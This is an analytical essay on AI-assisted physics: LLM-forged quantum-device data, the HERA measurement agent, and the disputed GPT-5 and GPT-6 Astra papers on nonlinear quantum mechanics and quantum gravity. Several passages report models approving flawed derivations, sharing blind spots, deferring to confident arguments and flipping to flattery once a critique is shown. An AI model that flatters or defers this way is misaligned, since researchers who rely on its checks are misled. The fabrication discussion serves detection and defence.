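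Such data are easy to imitate because the clearest results in this field follow simple equations. A qubit is a textbook two-level system, and a quantum dot resembles the "particle in a box" that undergraduates study. An LLM can use these equations to imitate data without a large collection of real measurements. Papers also typically show only five to ten data sets out of hundreds or thousands, so a forger has to make only a few consistent with each other. Frolov and Kravchenko do not report a blind test with referees, so their paper shows that convincing fakes are possible but does not measure how often they would pass review.

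Majorana research had problems with evidence before ChatGPT was released. In 2018 researchers working for Microsoft published what looked like conclusive data. Pittwire's *Physics isn't immune to the replication crisis* (2026), an article from Frolov's own university, recounts that he asked for the unpublished measurements because he had not seen such results in similar research. He and others found that the data had been unrepresentatively selected and manipulated, and the researchers retracted the paper.

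Frolov and his colleague Mourik also questioned a claim from a group in Copenhagen. Scientific American reports that the group released more data in 2020, and that the two critics considered it incomplete and in conflict with the central claims. Frolov and Mourik had co-authored an earlier report of Majorana evidence, which became less convincing when researchers found ordinary effects that look the same.

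Choosing among genuine measurements can mislead as badly as inventing them. Frolov and his collaborators tried to replicate four experiments with striking results and found another explanation each time. According to CNRS's *Sharing data to make science more reliable*, such patterns often arise from fine-tuning in complex samples. A researcher who adjusts a device until the expected pattern appears may sincerely believe the result. The University of Minnesota's *Pribiag part of team tackling confirmation bias in condensed matter physics* presents the four cases as warnings against relying on one piece of evidence.

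Frolov and Kravchenko propose, as a defence against both problems, that researchers publish their raw data in bulk, along with their code and details of their methods. A long experiment leaves thousands of files with timestamps, temperatures and instrument settings. Each device also has its own pattern of peaks and dips, which should recur from one measurement to the next. ChatGPT could imitate a few data sets, but it lost track of its changes over a longer series. When the data are genuine, an archive lets readers see the measurements that researchers left out of the paper.

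Frolov and Kravchenko consider the alternatives weaker. Forgers can design data to pass statistical tests, and better detectors will encourage better fakes. A forger can avoid an AI company's watermark by switching to another company. A tamper-proof record of each file does not help if someone alters the data before recording it.

They are right to recommend archives only "for the time being". The barriers they found were ChatGPT's limited memory and poor consistency, and agents that keep files and run code for hours may overcome both. An archive also offers protection only if someone with the right expertise examines it.

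### What makes an experiment decisive

Before an experiment can settle an AI-generated claim, someone must fix the prediction, the method of analysis and the result that would count against the claim. Otherwise an LLM can explain almost any outcome afterwards.

In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) followed this rule when they tested an agent that measures quantum devices at low temperatures. The agent had to determine how the carbon sheets were stacked in two graphene samples. A human expert measured both samples first, and the researchers sealed the expert's conclusions. A written protocol specified the form of HERA's answer and how the researchers would compare it with the expert's. It also required them to publish every session, so they could not hide a failure. HERA matched the expert on both samples.

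The claim also needs a rival that predicts something measurably different. In the three-layer sample, one stacking order should make the electrical resistance oscillate at a single frequency as the magnetic field changes, and the other at two. HERA found only one frequency, but this did not rule out the second stacking order, because the other frequency would have completed at most one oscillation over the range of fields used and so could not have been detected. HERA treated that frequency as unresolved and instead measured the effective mass of the charge carriers, which pointed to the two-frequency stacking. A finer measurement later revealed the second frequency.

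For foundational claims, the difference between competing predictions is often too small to measure. Suppose an AI-generated theory predicts a value of 1.001 where standard quantum mechanics predicts 1.000. An instrument with an uncertainty of 0.01 might read 1.001, but that reading would not favour the new theory. Empirically equivalent interpretations make the same predictions, so the proposed experiment with an AI observer, discussed later, is designed to test assumptions that lead to different predictions.

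Open raw data let other people check whether a result supports the conclusion. Gomez and colleagues repeated the four-layer measurement without most of the laboratory's guidance. One model reached the wrong answer, and another reached the right one, but the expert judged two of the second model's four lines of evidence wrong. A reader who saw only the final answer would have counted the second model's attempt as a success. The published archives include the raw data, the agents' notebooks and full transcripts.

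The last requirement is replication by another group with its own equipment and analysis. HERA's record covers only two samples, and both had the more stable type of stacking, so an agent that always guessed the stable type would have scored just as well. The Nanjing experiment involved a laboratory other than the one that designed it, but Krenn was a co-author, so replication by an outside group could still add evidence. When Frolov's team submitted replications to the journals that had published the original claims, editors rejected them as not novel or no longer relevant. The combined study appeared in *Science* in January 2026, two years after the first submission.

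## GPT-5 and nonlinear quantum mechanics: a published claim that tested the wrong thing

In late 2025, *Physics Letters B* accepted a paper by Stephen Hsu, a theoretical physicist at Michigan State University. The paper's main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5, and Hsu said in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he thought this was a first for a published article in theoretical physics. Greg Brockman of OpenAI publicized it. Within weeks, Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London argued that the paper's central test measures the wrong property.

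### Can quantum evolution depend on the state?

The Schrödinger equation is linear because its Hamiltonian, the operator that represents energy and determines how the state changes over time, does not depend on the state itself. In 1989 Steven Weinberg studied equations in which it does. A simple example adds a term ⟨O⟩O to the Hamiltonian, where O is a measurable quantity and ⟨O⟩ is its average in the current state. Unlike the collapse theories, Weinberg's equations contain no randomness.

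Nicolas Gisin in 1990 and Joseph Polchinski in 1991 showed that such equations would allow signals faster than light, which relativity forbids. Three decades later, David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed a version meant to avoid this. In their model, the evolution at each point depends only on averages in its past light cone, the set of earlier events from which light could have reached it. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) looks for a general condition that any nonlinear theory must meet to be compatible with relativity.

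### Why different slicings must agree

In relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. To describe how a field evolves, a physicist has to cut spacetime into slices and treat each slice as one moment. Many slicings are possible, and a slice may even bulge forward in one region and lag in another. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger found a form of the Schrödinger equation that works for all of them:

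iħ δ|Ψ,Σ⟩/δσ(x) = H(x)|Ψ,Σ⟩

Here |Ψ,Σ⟩ is the state of the field on the slice Σ, and H(x) is the energy density at the point x. The left side describes how the state changes when the slice moves slightly forward at x and stays fixed everywhere else.

Now take two points x and y that are spacelike separated, meaning that light could not travel from either to the other. Relativity does not say which comes first, so moving the slice at x and then at y must give the same state as moving it at y and then at x. A small move ε at x multiplies the state by 1 − iεH(x)/ħ. Multiplying out the two moves in both orders and subtracting leaves

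−(ε²/ħ²) [H(x)H(y) − H(y)H(x)] |Ψ⟩

The expression in square brackets, [H(x), H(y)], is the commutator of the two energy densities. It has to be zero, and in ordinary quantum field theory it is, because of microcausality, the rule that quantities at spacelike-separated points commute, meaning that the order in which they act makes no difference.

GPT-5 extended this argument to nonlinear theories. Add a term N_x that depends on the state. A move at y now changes the state, and the changed state changes N_x before the slice moves at x. Call that change δ_yN_x, and call the reverse effect δ_xN_y. The two orders then agree only if

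[H(x) + N_x, H(y) + N_y] + iħ(δ_yN_x − δ_xN_y) = 0

The commutator is the old condition plus new terms, those containing δ, which exist only when the evolution depends on the state.

### From the equation to the conclusion

Hsu applied the condition to three models. In the first, a local version of Weinberg's proposal, N_x is λ⟨O(x)⟩O(x), where λ sets the strength. Moving the slice at y changes ⟨O(x)⟩ by an amount proportional to the average of a commutator between an operator at y and one at x. Microcausality makes that commutator zero. The other commutators vanish for the same reason, so the model satisfies the condition.

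In the second model, the evolution at x depends on averages over a whole region around it. A move at y changes the average at y, which immediately changes the evolution at x, so the model fails. Hsu calculates that the third model, which is of the Kaplan–Rajendran type, also fails, because the past light cones of x and y overlap.

The first result was awkward because Gisin and Polchinski had shown that Weinberg's equations allow faster-than-light signals. Hsu argued that the model fails after all because microcausality would not last. In a linear theory, a single unitary transformation (one that preserves total probability) carries every operator forward in time and preserves the commutators. A nonlinear theory has no single transformation that works for every state, so Hsu concluded that commutators that start at zero need not stay zero. Hsu makes a stronger claim in the paper's abstract,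 that nonlinear changes to quantum mechanics lead to violations of microcausality.

Lajos Diósi, one of the physicists behind the Diósi–Penrose collapse model, rejected this step. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics*, argued in February that the local equation satisfies the condition. In September he published a more general proof, *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026). Choose a starting state and solve the equation. The average ⟨O⟩ is then a known function of time, so the Hamiltonian is an ordinary one that varies with time, and it generates a unitary transformation U. A different starting state would give a different U, but for any one starting state the same U carries all the operators forward. If A and B commute at the start, then later

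(U†AU)(U†BU) = U†ABU = U†BAU = (U†BU)(U†AU)

because UU† = 1. They still commute, so microcausality survives and the local model passes.

Hsu had also relied on a 2014 paper that he wrote with Chiu Man Ho, in which nonlinear evolution instantly entangles two distant systems. Diósi replies that the nonlinearity in that paper was already nonlocal. A local nonlinearity can't have this effect, because its Hamiltonian is the sum of one term that acts only on system A and one that acts only on system B, so two unentangled systems stay unentangled. Diósi adds that semiclassical gravity, in which gravity responds to the average energy of matter, would be inconsistent with relativity if Hsu were right.

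Diósi's September paper also contains a minor error. In one example, a spin turns about the vertical axis, and the angle φ of its horizontal part changes at a rate proportional to cos φ. A spin that starts at 90° should therefore stay there, but in the solution he prints, it turns. The formula is correct for a spin that starts at 0°, and the general proof does not use it.

### A test for locality

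In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) constructed a linear counterpart to each of Hsu's three models by replacing the average ⟨O⟩ with the operator O, so that the Hamiltonian no longer depends on the state. He then assumed microcausality and compared all six models under the condition.

| Hamiltonian | Same for every state (linear) | Depends on the state (nonlinear) |
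|---|---|---|
| Local: each term involves one point | passes | passes |
| Nonlocal: terms link distant points | fails | fails |
| Retarded: terms link a point to its past | fails | fails |

The result in this comparison depends only on whether the theory is local, regardless of whether it is linear, so the condition tests whether the Hamiltonian is local. A physicist who used it to look for harmful nonlinearity would accept the local Weinberg model, even though it allows signalling, and would reject nonlocal linear theories.

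Nirmalya Kajuri's *AI's First Physics Paper* refined this point. If an operator in the Hamiltonian links two distant points, the commutators do not vanish but the δ terms do. The commutators vanish and the δ terms remain if the Hamiltonian is nonlocal only because it depends on an average taken at another point. GPT-5's extra terms therefore detect nonlocality in how the evolution depends on the state, but not nonlinearity that acts at a single point.

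### How a nonlinear spin would send a signal

The flaw that Gisin and Polchinski found depends on entanglement, which plays no part in the new condition. Suppose Alice and Bob share two spins in the singlet state,

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

so that measurements along the same axis always give opposite results. Bob's spin evolves under

H = g⟨σz⟩σz

where σz is the spin along the vertical axis, which a measurement finds to be +1 or −1, and g sets the strength. This Hamiltonian acts like a vertical magnetic field whose strength and direction depend on the spin's own average, and it makes the spin precess, or turn about the vertical. Before Alice measures anything, ⟨σz⟩ is zero for Bob's spin, so nothing happens.

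Alice now measures her spin along an axis tilted from the vertical by an angle θ, towards the x direction. Bob's spin collapses to the opposite of her result. It points along the tilted axis or against it, with equal probability:

along: ⟨σx⟩ = sin θ, ⟨σz⟩ = cos θ

against: ⟨σx⟩ = −sin θ, ⟨σz⟩ = −cos θ

After a time t, the first state has turned through φ = 2gt cos θ/ħ. The second has turned through −φ, because the sign of its ⟨σz⟩ is reversed. Turning a spin moves part of its x component into the y direction, in proportion to the sine of the angle:

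along: ⟨σy⟩ = sin θ sin φ

against: ⟨σy⟩ = (−sin θ) sin(−φ) = sin θ sin φ

The two minus signs cancel, so Bob's average is sin θ sin φ whichever result Alice gets. If she tilts her axis by 45° and Bob waits until φ is 90°, his average is 0.71, and about 85% of his measurements along y give +1. If she measures along the vertical instead, his spin has no horizontal part to turn, so his average stays at 0 and half of his measurements give +1.

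Alice can use this difference to send a message. With 20 shared pairs, she measures all of her particles along the tilted axis for "yes" or the vertical axis for "no". Bob expects about 17 results of +1 for "yes" and about 10 for "no". If he is far enough away, he can read her answer before a light signal from her could reach him.

In ordinary quantum mechanics the field does not depend on the spin. With H = gσz both states turn the same way, so their values of ⟨σy⟩ are sin θ sin φ and −sin θ sin φ. These average to zero for every θ, so Bob learns nothing.

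In Oppenheim's own illustration, Alice measures along the vertical, which makes Bob's Hamiltonian nonzero. She has changed it from a distance, but Bob would notice nothing because a vertical spin does not precess. A tilted spin does, so the tilt lets him detect the change.

Oppenheim thinks nonlinear quantum mechanics has a deeper problem than signalling. In the ordinary theory, no measurement can distinguish an equal mixture of "up" and "down" spins from an equal mixture of the two tilted spins, and the same density matrix describes both. Under Bob's nonlinear Hamiltonian the two mixtures evolve differently, so the density matrix is no longer enough to predict what he will see. Oppenheim concludes that this would be a radically different theory, not just quantum mechanics with different dynamics.

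All of this assumes that Alice's measurement instantly collapses the shared state at any distance, and that ⟨σz⟩ then refers to Bob's collapsed state. If nothing collapses, ⟨σz⟩ averages over both of Alice's results and stays at zero. Kajuri notes that Kaplan and Rajendran avoid collapse for this kind of reason, but Oppenheim maintains that the Gisin–Polchinski result still applies to their model. In a many-worlds picture, which has no collapse, nonlinear evolution would also let people in different branches send each other messages.

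Collapse also explains why Hsu's two critics describe the local Weinberg model differently. Diósi says the model respects relativity's symmetry between slicings but loses causality, while Oppenheim says it violates that symmetry. The slicings agree under the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation, which describes only the smooth evolution between measurements. They disagree once the calculation includes a collapse, which the GPT-5 condition never does. Suppose Alice and Bob measure at spacelike separation. On a slicing that puts Alice's tilted measurement well before Bob's, his spin precesses and the predicted average is 0.71. On a slicing that puts Bob's measurement first, his spin has not yet precessed and the predicted average is 0.

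### How the models checked the work

Hsu said on his podcast that he was testing models on his old papers, because he could judge their answers, and had not set out to write a paper with AI. He gave GPT-5 the 2014 paper and asked it to compare nonlinearity in ordinary quantum mechanics with nonlinearity in quantum field theory, where he said it must involve the state of the entire field. GPT-5 summarized the paper well, then offered to use the Tomonaga–Schwinger method to show why a nonlinear theory "cannot remain foliation independent without collapsing back to linear dynamics". Foliation independence is the requirement that all slicings of spacetime give the same results. Hsu told it to go ahead, and it produced the key equation within seconds.

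GPT-5 had therefore stated its conclusion before it derived the equation. The equation was sound, but a local nonlinear theory can satisfy it, so it did not support the conclusion. The conclusion also agreed with the paper that GPT-5 had just read, which may be why neither Hsu nor the models questioned it enough.

Hsu developed the result with what he calls a generator–verifier protocol. One model instance proposes a step, a second looks for mistakes, and the cycle repeats with the corrected version. His sample instruction told the second model it was a world-class theoretical physicist and asked it to review each equation and step of reasoning. He mainly used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Max. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that he added DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok-4 for the final rounds.

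The protocol did catch one bad idea. A model suggested using theorems from axiomatic quantum field theory, which Hsu did not know well. Some checkers approved and others objected, and further rounds never settled it. He studied the subject himself and decided the suggestion was wrong, because a nonlinear theory probably violates the axioms behind the theorems. He now treats continued disagreement among models as a strong warning and agreement as a fairly good sign, but not a guarantee.

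Hsu also warned that such work still needs experts. He compared the models to a brilliant but unreliable colleague, and wrote that frontier research by less experienced users, including PhD students, would probably produce "large volumes of subtly incorrect output". In his view, the most damaging mistakes are plausible proposals to borrow a method from another field, because the physicist usually knows only one of the two fields. GPT-5's proposal to use the Tomonaga–Schwinger method was such a proposal, although Hsu knew enough to check the algebra.

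### Why agreement between models can mislead

An article in The Spectator argued for such checking on the grounds that verification can cancel some of a model's noise. How much it cancels depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker catches 90% of flaws. If their misses are independent, two checkers together miss 1% of flaws, and five miss one in 100,000. If they all miss the same flaws, the group still misses 10%, however many checkers it has. A physicist who sees only the approvals can't tell which case applies.

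Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, and none of them noticed that the condition tests the wrong property. They recognized the flaw only after he pointed them to it, and GPT-5.1 then praised his objection. This suggests that the models share a blind spot. They come from different companies, but that did not make their checks independent. The test was informal, though, and the models are now about a year old.

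The models probably missed the error partly because they learn from much of the same physics literature. Their task is another likely cause, since a checker that goes through a derivation line by line can approve every line without noticing that the equation doesn't address the question. Another problem is that revising a text until the checkers stop objecting removes the mistakes they can detect but may leave all the others.

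Late agreement is also weak evidence. When Hsu asked the models to apply the condition to the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, Gemini and Qwen-Max first got it wrong, then accepted GPT-5's answer after several rounds. They may have understood their mistakes or deferred to a confident argument. Oppenheim saw similar behaviour with a *Nature* paper by Aziz and Howl, which claims that classical gravity can produce entanglement. A model praised the paper and could not find its mistakes, even when he said there were at least two. After seeing his critique, it agreed that the paper was fatally flawed.

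Applying the condition to theories whose status was already known would have been a better check. A test for harmful nonlinearity should reject the local Weinberg model but not a linear theory. Oppenheim's six Hamiltonians provide such a check, which takes only a few lines of algebra.

### What peer review missed

Hsu says the referee asked him to apply the condition to the Kaplan–Rajendran model. The request was reasonable, but it added another nonlocal case to a paper that had no linear case for comparison. The published paper also kept its claim about microcausality, even though its own calculation for the Weinberg model gives the opposite result without that claim.

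In the manuscript's acknowledgements, Hsu wrote that he used AI models mainly to check results, format the text and explore related work, so a referee would not have learned from them where the idea came from. He disclosed GPT-5's larger role in the companion article. A commenter on Peter Woit's blog thought this might break the journal's rules. A referee who knew the idea's origin might have questioned the paper's premise more closely, though the mathematics would have been the same.

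Hsu has defended the result. On the podcast he called the condition necessary but not sufficient, so a theory that passes may still be unacceptable. This is a defense of the equation, since a necessary condition does not have to exclude every bad theory, but it doesn't support the claim that nonlinear theories in general violate the condition. In a comment on Oppenheim's blog, he suggested that the condition may be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks, because the Kaplan–Rajendran model fails it. He added that nonlinearity deserves a closer look in quantum field theory, and that real no-go theorems are notoriously hard to produce. He also denies that the paper is slop, and says some who called it that could not understand it.

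Kajuri judged the paper less harshly than Oppenheim did. He said he would have been quite impressed if one of his graduate students had had the central idea, and he considered the rejection of the Kaplan–Rajendran model potentially the paper's most important result. That rejection depends on what the averages in the model mean. Hsu's calculation uses the current state to evaluate the average at an earlier point, and that state changes when the slice moves forward at y. If the average instead means the value at the earlier time, a later move cannot change it, and the extra terms vanish.

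Kajuri also raised an objection the models had missed. Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan had shown that, in more than two spacetime dimensions, evolution between arbitrary slices generally has no unitary description in the usual space of states, even for a field without interactions. The Tomonaga–Schwinger equation may therefore not be well defined. Hsu replied that their result concerns the accumulated evolution between distant slices, whereas his condition concerns tiny moves, which could fail to commute for separate reasons. His distinction is sound, but it leaves open what the condition implies for a theory whose evolution over longer periods is in doubt.

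Woit argued in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that fundamental theory already had no way of recognizing and suppressing worthless work, and that LLMs would add much more of it. He compared Hsu's paper with those of the Bogdanoff brothers, which reputable journals had published although they were obvious nonsense. He wrote that Hsu's was harder to deal with because only an expert willing to study it closely would find the flaws. Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist who had not yet read the paper in detail, replied that "nonsense" was too harsh. She thought papers written with GPT were no worse than the average human paper on the foundations of quantum mechanics, where authors often confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity.

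Even Oppenheim missed the error at first. In the first version of his essay *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025), he called the paper unnecessary because Gisin and Polchinski had settled the question 35 years earlier, and said he had no reason to believe it was wrong. On 7 December he added a correction saying that, on closer inspection, the paper's condition did not test for nonlinearity at all.

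## GPT-6 Astra and quantum gravity: judging a candidate theory without new data

Hsu's paper made one claim about one equation, so six simple Hamiltonians were enough to expose the flaw. A whole theory of quantum gravity is much harder to test. *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), a preprint posted on 25 November, proposes such a theory for empty spacetime. Chandrasekaran says in the acknowledgements that he developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months, using about 400 million tokens, the word fragments that LLMs read and write. OpenAI provided the computing.

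Venkatesa Chandrasekaran is the only author and gives Stanford University as his affiliation. He also thanks his "OpenAI colleagues", and the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) calls him an OpenAI physicist. At an OpenAI event in October, he had said that on another project he chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while agents develop calculations, try alternatives and revise arguments. He added that only humans can judge whether a result is legitimate, particularly where software cannot check the proof.

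### Why gravity resists quantization

The usual way to quantize gravity starts with flat spacetime and treats small ripples in it as gravitons. Gravitons interact more strongly at higher momentum. A calculation has to include intermediate gravitons of every wavelength, and the shortest ones make the sums infinite. In the theory of electrons and light, physicists can absorb such infinities into a few measured constants, such as the electron's charge. In pure gravity, a two-loop calculation already requires a new constant that Einstein's equations do not contain, and higher orders require more. The theory then has too many unknown constants to predict what happens at very high energies.

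Canonical quantization doesn't assume that spacetime is flat. It replaces the quantities in the classical theory with quantum operators. The order of multiplication doesn't matter for classical quantities, but it does for operators. For a position q and its momentum p, the classical expression q²p² could become qp²q or the average of q²p² and p²q². These two operators differ by ħ², so one classical theory can lead to several quantum theories.

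General relativity also has constraints, conditions that every allowed state must meet. One requires the Hamiltonian to give zero when it acts on the state. In quantum mechanics the Hamiltonian determines how the state changes, so under this constraint the state of the universe would never change. Physicists call this the problem of time.

Oppenheim (2026) writes in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the original canonical programme stalled in the 1980s, partly because of these problems. Loop quantum gravity is its best-developed descendant, and nobody has yet shown that general relativity emerges from it. Oppenheim, whose rival "postquantum" theory keeps spacetime classical, thinks the whole approach is backwards, since nature never started with a classical theory and quantized it. That objection applies equally to work done without AI, but most of his others are specific to this paper.

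### From light cones to quantum states

Chandrasekaran studies a causal diamond, the region of all events that can receive a signal from one event and send a signal to a later one. Two null cones bound it, one formed by light spreading out from the first event and the other by light converging on the second. The cones meet at a closed surface called the corner.

On a null cone the constraints become much simpler. Consider a narrow bundle of neighbouring light rays with cross-sectional area r². A gravitational wave shears the bundle, stretching it one way and squeezing it another. If u measures progress along the rays, the constraint is

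d²r/du² = −f r

where f depends on the shear and is never negative. A physicist can therefore choose the gravitational waves freely and calculate the area from them. Oppenheim considers this classical part sound. Because Chandrasekaran solves the constraints before he quantizes anything, he never has to impose them on a quantum state.

Shear also increases the value of u at which a bundle reaches a given r. A bundle that starts from a point with r growing at rate 1 reaches r = 1 at u = 1 without shear, and at about u = 1.05 if f is 0.25 throughout. The value of u at the corner therefore depends on both the corner's area and the gravitational waves, so an upper limit on that value restricts both.

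Chandrasekaran then turns the remaining variables into operators, builds states from Gaussian wave functions and argues that all transition amplitudes are finite. He computes the amplitude for going from one state to another through an intermediate surface by summing over every state on that surface. If the evolution preserves total probability, a standard inequality limits the size of this sum. This is true in any quantum theory, so the hard part is to show that evolution in quantum gravity preserves total probability. He represents evolution by elements of an algebra whose rules make them preserve it, so much of the finiteness comes from how he defined the algebra.

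His worked example is the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons. Let s be the corner's area divided by 4Għ, where G is Newton's constant and the speed of light is 1. The amplitude is

(1/2s²) Σ exp(−2ik/s)/k²

where k runs over the whole numbers and larger values mean shorter wavelengths. Each exponential has size 1, so the sum can't exceed that of 1/k², which is π²/6. Now expand in powers of G before summing. The exponential becomes 1 − 2ik/s + …, and the second term turns 1/k² into 1/k, whose sum grows without limit. The full answer is finite, and the infinity comes only from expanding too early.

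The mathematics is right, and the infinities of gravity might have a similar origin. But Chandrasekaran chose the phase exp(−2ik/s) rather than deriving it from the theory's own evolution. He mentions the two-loop infinity in graviton scattering but does not calculate that amplitude. The example shows how an infinity could disappear, but not that the known infinities of gravity do.

### Entropy from counting microstates

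Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s that a black hole has an entropy given by the formula for s, with the horizon's area in place of the corner's. Entropy is normally the logarithm of the number of microscopic states that look the same from outside. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, s is about 10⁷⁷. A quantum theory of gravity should identify and count these states. Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa did this in string theory in 1996 for a special class of charged black holes, and their count gave the right entropy.

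Oppenheim proposes such a count as a quick check on any candidate theory and says that this paper does not contain one. Chandrasekaran instead gives each state a weight of e⁻ˢ. The weight comes from boosts, changes between observers in relative motion. The operator that generates boosts at the corner is the area divided by 8πG. A boost through an imaginary angle acts like a rotation, and a full turn of 2π produces the factor e⁻ˢ. If Z is the sum of all the weights, each state has probability e⁻ˢ/Z, and the entropy is

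average of s + ln Z

This formula holds whatever s stands for. The area term in the answer comes from the weights. Physicists have used the imaginary-boost argument for decades.

The number of states affects Z and therefore the result. Chandrasekaran argues that ln Z grows only as fast as the logarithm of the area, and infers in a footnote that the number of states is roughly eˢ. But he assumes that the average area is that of a large black hole. If s = 100, each state has a weight of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so such states barely affect the average unless there are around 10⁴³ of them. Oppenheim's objection therefore holds, because assuming that large black holes dominate the average amounts to assuming that the number of states grows about as fast as eˢ, which a count was supposed to establish.

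### A proof that may assume its conclusion

The entropy calculation also requires the total weight Z to be finite. Chandrasekaran derives this from his claim that a causal diamond of limited size has a finite-dimensional Hilbert space, meaning it has only finitely many independent quantum states. In ordinary quantum field theory, any region has infinitely many. Oppenheim says the proof is circular because it assumes a finite trace, which here means a finite Z.

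The proof assumes there are infinitely many states and derives a contradiction. The limit on the clock also limits the corner's area, so infinitely many of these states must have almost the same area. A boost at the corner changes each state only by a phase that depends on its area, so it has almost no measurable effect on this group. But in a smooth spacetime, a boost measurably weakens the correlation between gravitons on opposite sides of the corner, by about 21% for a boost of size 1.

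Chandrasekaran next cuts the spacetime at the corner and adds up the contributions of all the states there. He groups the states by area, so that states with other areas carry little weight in each group. After he subtracts a chosen constant, every partial sum is zero or negative, but the same calculation without the cut gives a positive number. He argues that cutting a spacetime and rejoining it cannot change the result, so the number of states must be finite.

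This contradiction requires the sum over states to have a definite value. Chandrasekaran shows that every state has at least some minimum weight w. If there were infinitely many states, the total weight would be infinite, and a sum of infinitely many contributions that do not shrink need not have a definite value. For example, the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … gives 0 if the terms are paired from the start and 1 if the pairing begins with the second term. Requiring a definite value therefore in effect requires a finite total weight Z. There could then be at most Z/w states, and the argument about gravitons would be unnecessary.

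Oppenheim is therefore right in substance, although a finite trace is not among the proof's stated premises. Chandrasekaran could defend the requirement as a physical principle, since the result should not depend on where he cuts, but he would then be assuming that the principle holds for these sums. He accepts an infinite trace in his own introductory example, a simplified theory of gravity in two dimensions.

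### Diffeomorphism invariance

In general relativity, physical results don't depend on the coordinates physicists use to label events or on how they slice spacetime into moments, a symmetry called diffeomorphism invariance. Hsu's condition required different slicings to give the same results in a fixed spacetime, but in quantum gravity they must do so even though spacetime fluctuates. Quantizing a classical theory can break one of its symmetries, for instance through the choice of operator order.

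Chandrasekaran removes the dependence on coordinates at the classical stage, when he solves the constraints. For the quantum theory, he says that invariance requires an amplitude to be the same wherever he cuts the region, and his finiteness proof relies on this. An appendix lists invariance as the first of five conditions on amplitudes. Oppenheim objects that this makes the central requirement an axiom, and that the paper shows neither that the axioms are consistent nor that any theory satisfies them.

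That objection overlooks a later argument in the same appendix that the quantized theory does satisfy the conditions. However, that argument relies on calculating traces over Hilbert spaces from earlier in the paper, where Chandrasekaran used invariance to prove that the traces were finite. The appendix therefore can't provide independent support for invariance.

Oppenheim also expects the quantum theory to depend on how the constraints are solved, and to disagree with Dirac quantization, which imposes the constraints on the quantum states. He says the paper does not compare the two. Chandrasekaran acknowledges a related gap in a footnote. He has to choose a particular state to build the Hilbert space, and he leaves it to future work whether different choices lead to equivalent theories. A convincing test would be to calculate one amplitude in two ways and check that the answers agree beyond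 the classical approximation.

### The classical limit

To show that his theory recovers general relativity where quantum effects are negligible, Chandrasekaran starts with a quantum state concentrated around a smooth classical geometry. He uses Weyl ordering, a standard rule that treats the possible operator orders symmetrically. The quantum equation of motion then equals the classical one plus corrections that vanish as ħ goes to zero, so the average geometry follows Einstein's equations. He also calculates the first correction, in which graviton fluctuations act as an extra source of gravity.

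Weyl ordering is designed to return the classical equations when ħ is small, so it gives this result for almost any classical theory. The check is therefore much easier for a theory that starts from general relativity than for one that starts from something else, such as strings. The hard part is to show that the Hamiltonian is a well-defined operator when the gravitational field has infinitely many modes, and that the state stays concentrated for long enough.

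Oppenheim objects that the argument relies on a Hamiltonian operator that the paper never constructs. The main text gives a classical Hamiltonian and the rule for ordering it, but does not show that the resulting operator is well defined. Chandrasekaran is more careful about the clock. He explains what a well-defined clock operator requires and argues that his meets the requirement. For the Hamiltonian, he has derived only that Einstein's equations follow from a suitable one if it exists.

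### Recovering a coefficient that was already known

The most specific number in the paper is a small correction to the entropy of a black hole. Ashoke Sen had already calculated it by another method. For an uncharged black hole of fixed mass, counting every possible rotation, the entropy is

s + (106/45) ln s + …

For a black hole with the Sun's mass, the correction is about 420, compared with a main term of 10⁷⁷. Nobody could measure a correction that small, so agreement with Sen's result is the only available check.

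Chandrasekaran gets the number in three steps. He starts with a standard formula for graviton fluctuations around a smooth black hole, which multiplies 53/45 by a measure of curvature and gives a coefficient of 106/45 for a spherical horizon. He then adds up black holes of different areas, which raises the coefficient by 1/2, and converts the result to a fixed mass, which lowers it by the same amount.

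So the final coefficient is the one the standard formula gave at the start. Sen's calculation also depends on graviton fluctuations around a smooth black hole. The agreement is a useful check on signs, factors of two and the treatment of boundaries, where mistakes are easy to make. It does little to test the new parts of the theory, because any theory that reduces to general relativity at low energies, with no other massless particles, should give the same number.

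The match would also be weaker evidence if the author had adjusted the derivation to produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct theory always gives Sen's coefficient and that one wrong theory in 100 gives it by luck. If the author didn't know the coefficient beforehand, a match would multiply the odds in favour of the theory by 100. But if the author knew it and kept revising the derivation until it appeared, and half of all wrong theories could be made to match in this way, a match would only double the odds.

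Nothing in the paper shows that Chandrasekaran or Astra worked like this. But he cites Sen's result, and a finished derivation does not show how many earlier versions gave a different number, though the record of his sessions with Astra could. Einstein's calculation of Mercury's orbit was also a postdiction, but he had nothing to adjust. Chandrasekaran could get closer to that standard by applying his procedure, unchanged, to rotating black holes or to gravity with added particles, and publishing the numbers before comparing them with other calculations.

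### Twenty-one obstacles and a swarm of referees

Oppenheim also had a swarm of Claude agents referee the paper. The agents listed the obstacles to canonical quantization known from the literature, then checked whether the paper made progress on each.

| The agents' verdict | Obstacles |
|---|---|
| Solved | 1 |
| Sidestepped | 7 |
| Assumed away | 6 |
| Not mentioned | 7 |

Oppenheim describes the solved obstacle as minor and says the paper handles it with a standard trick. He published the agents' work so others could check it. He says he did not check every detail of the agents' verification, but knows the subject well enough to be confident that the paper has not established its claims.

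The verdict that the paper never mentions an obstacle is easy to check, because anyone can search the text. People may disagree about whether the paper solves a problem or only sidesteps it. For example, solving the constraints before quantizing avoids much of the problem of time, and a supporter of that approach could call this a solution. Some obstacles on a list drawn from the general literature may not apply to Chandrasekaran's version.

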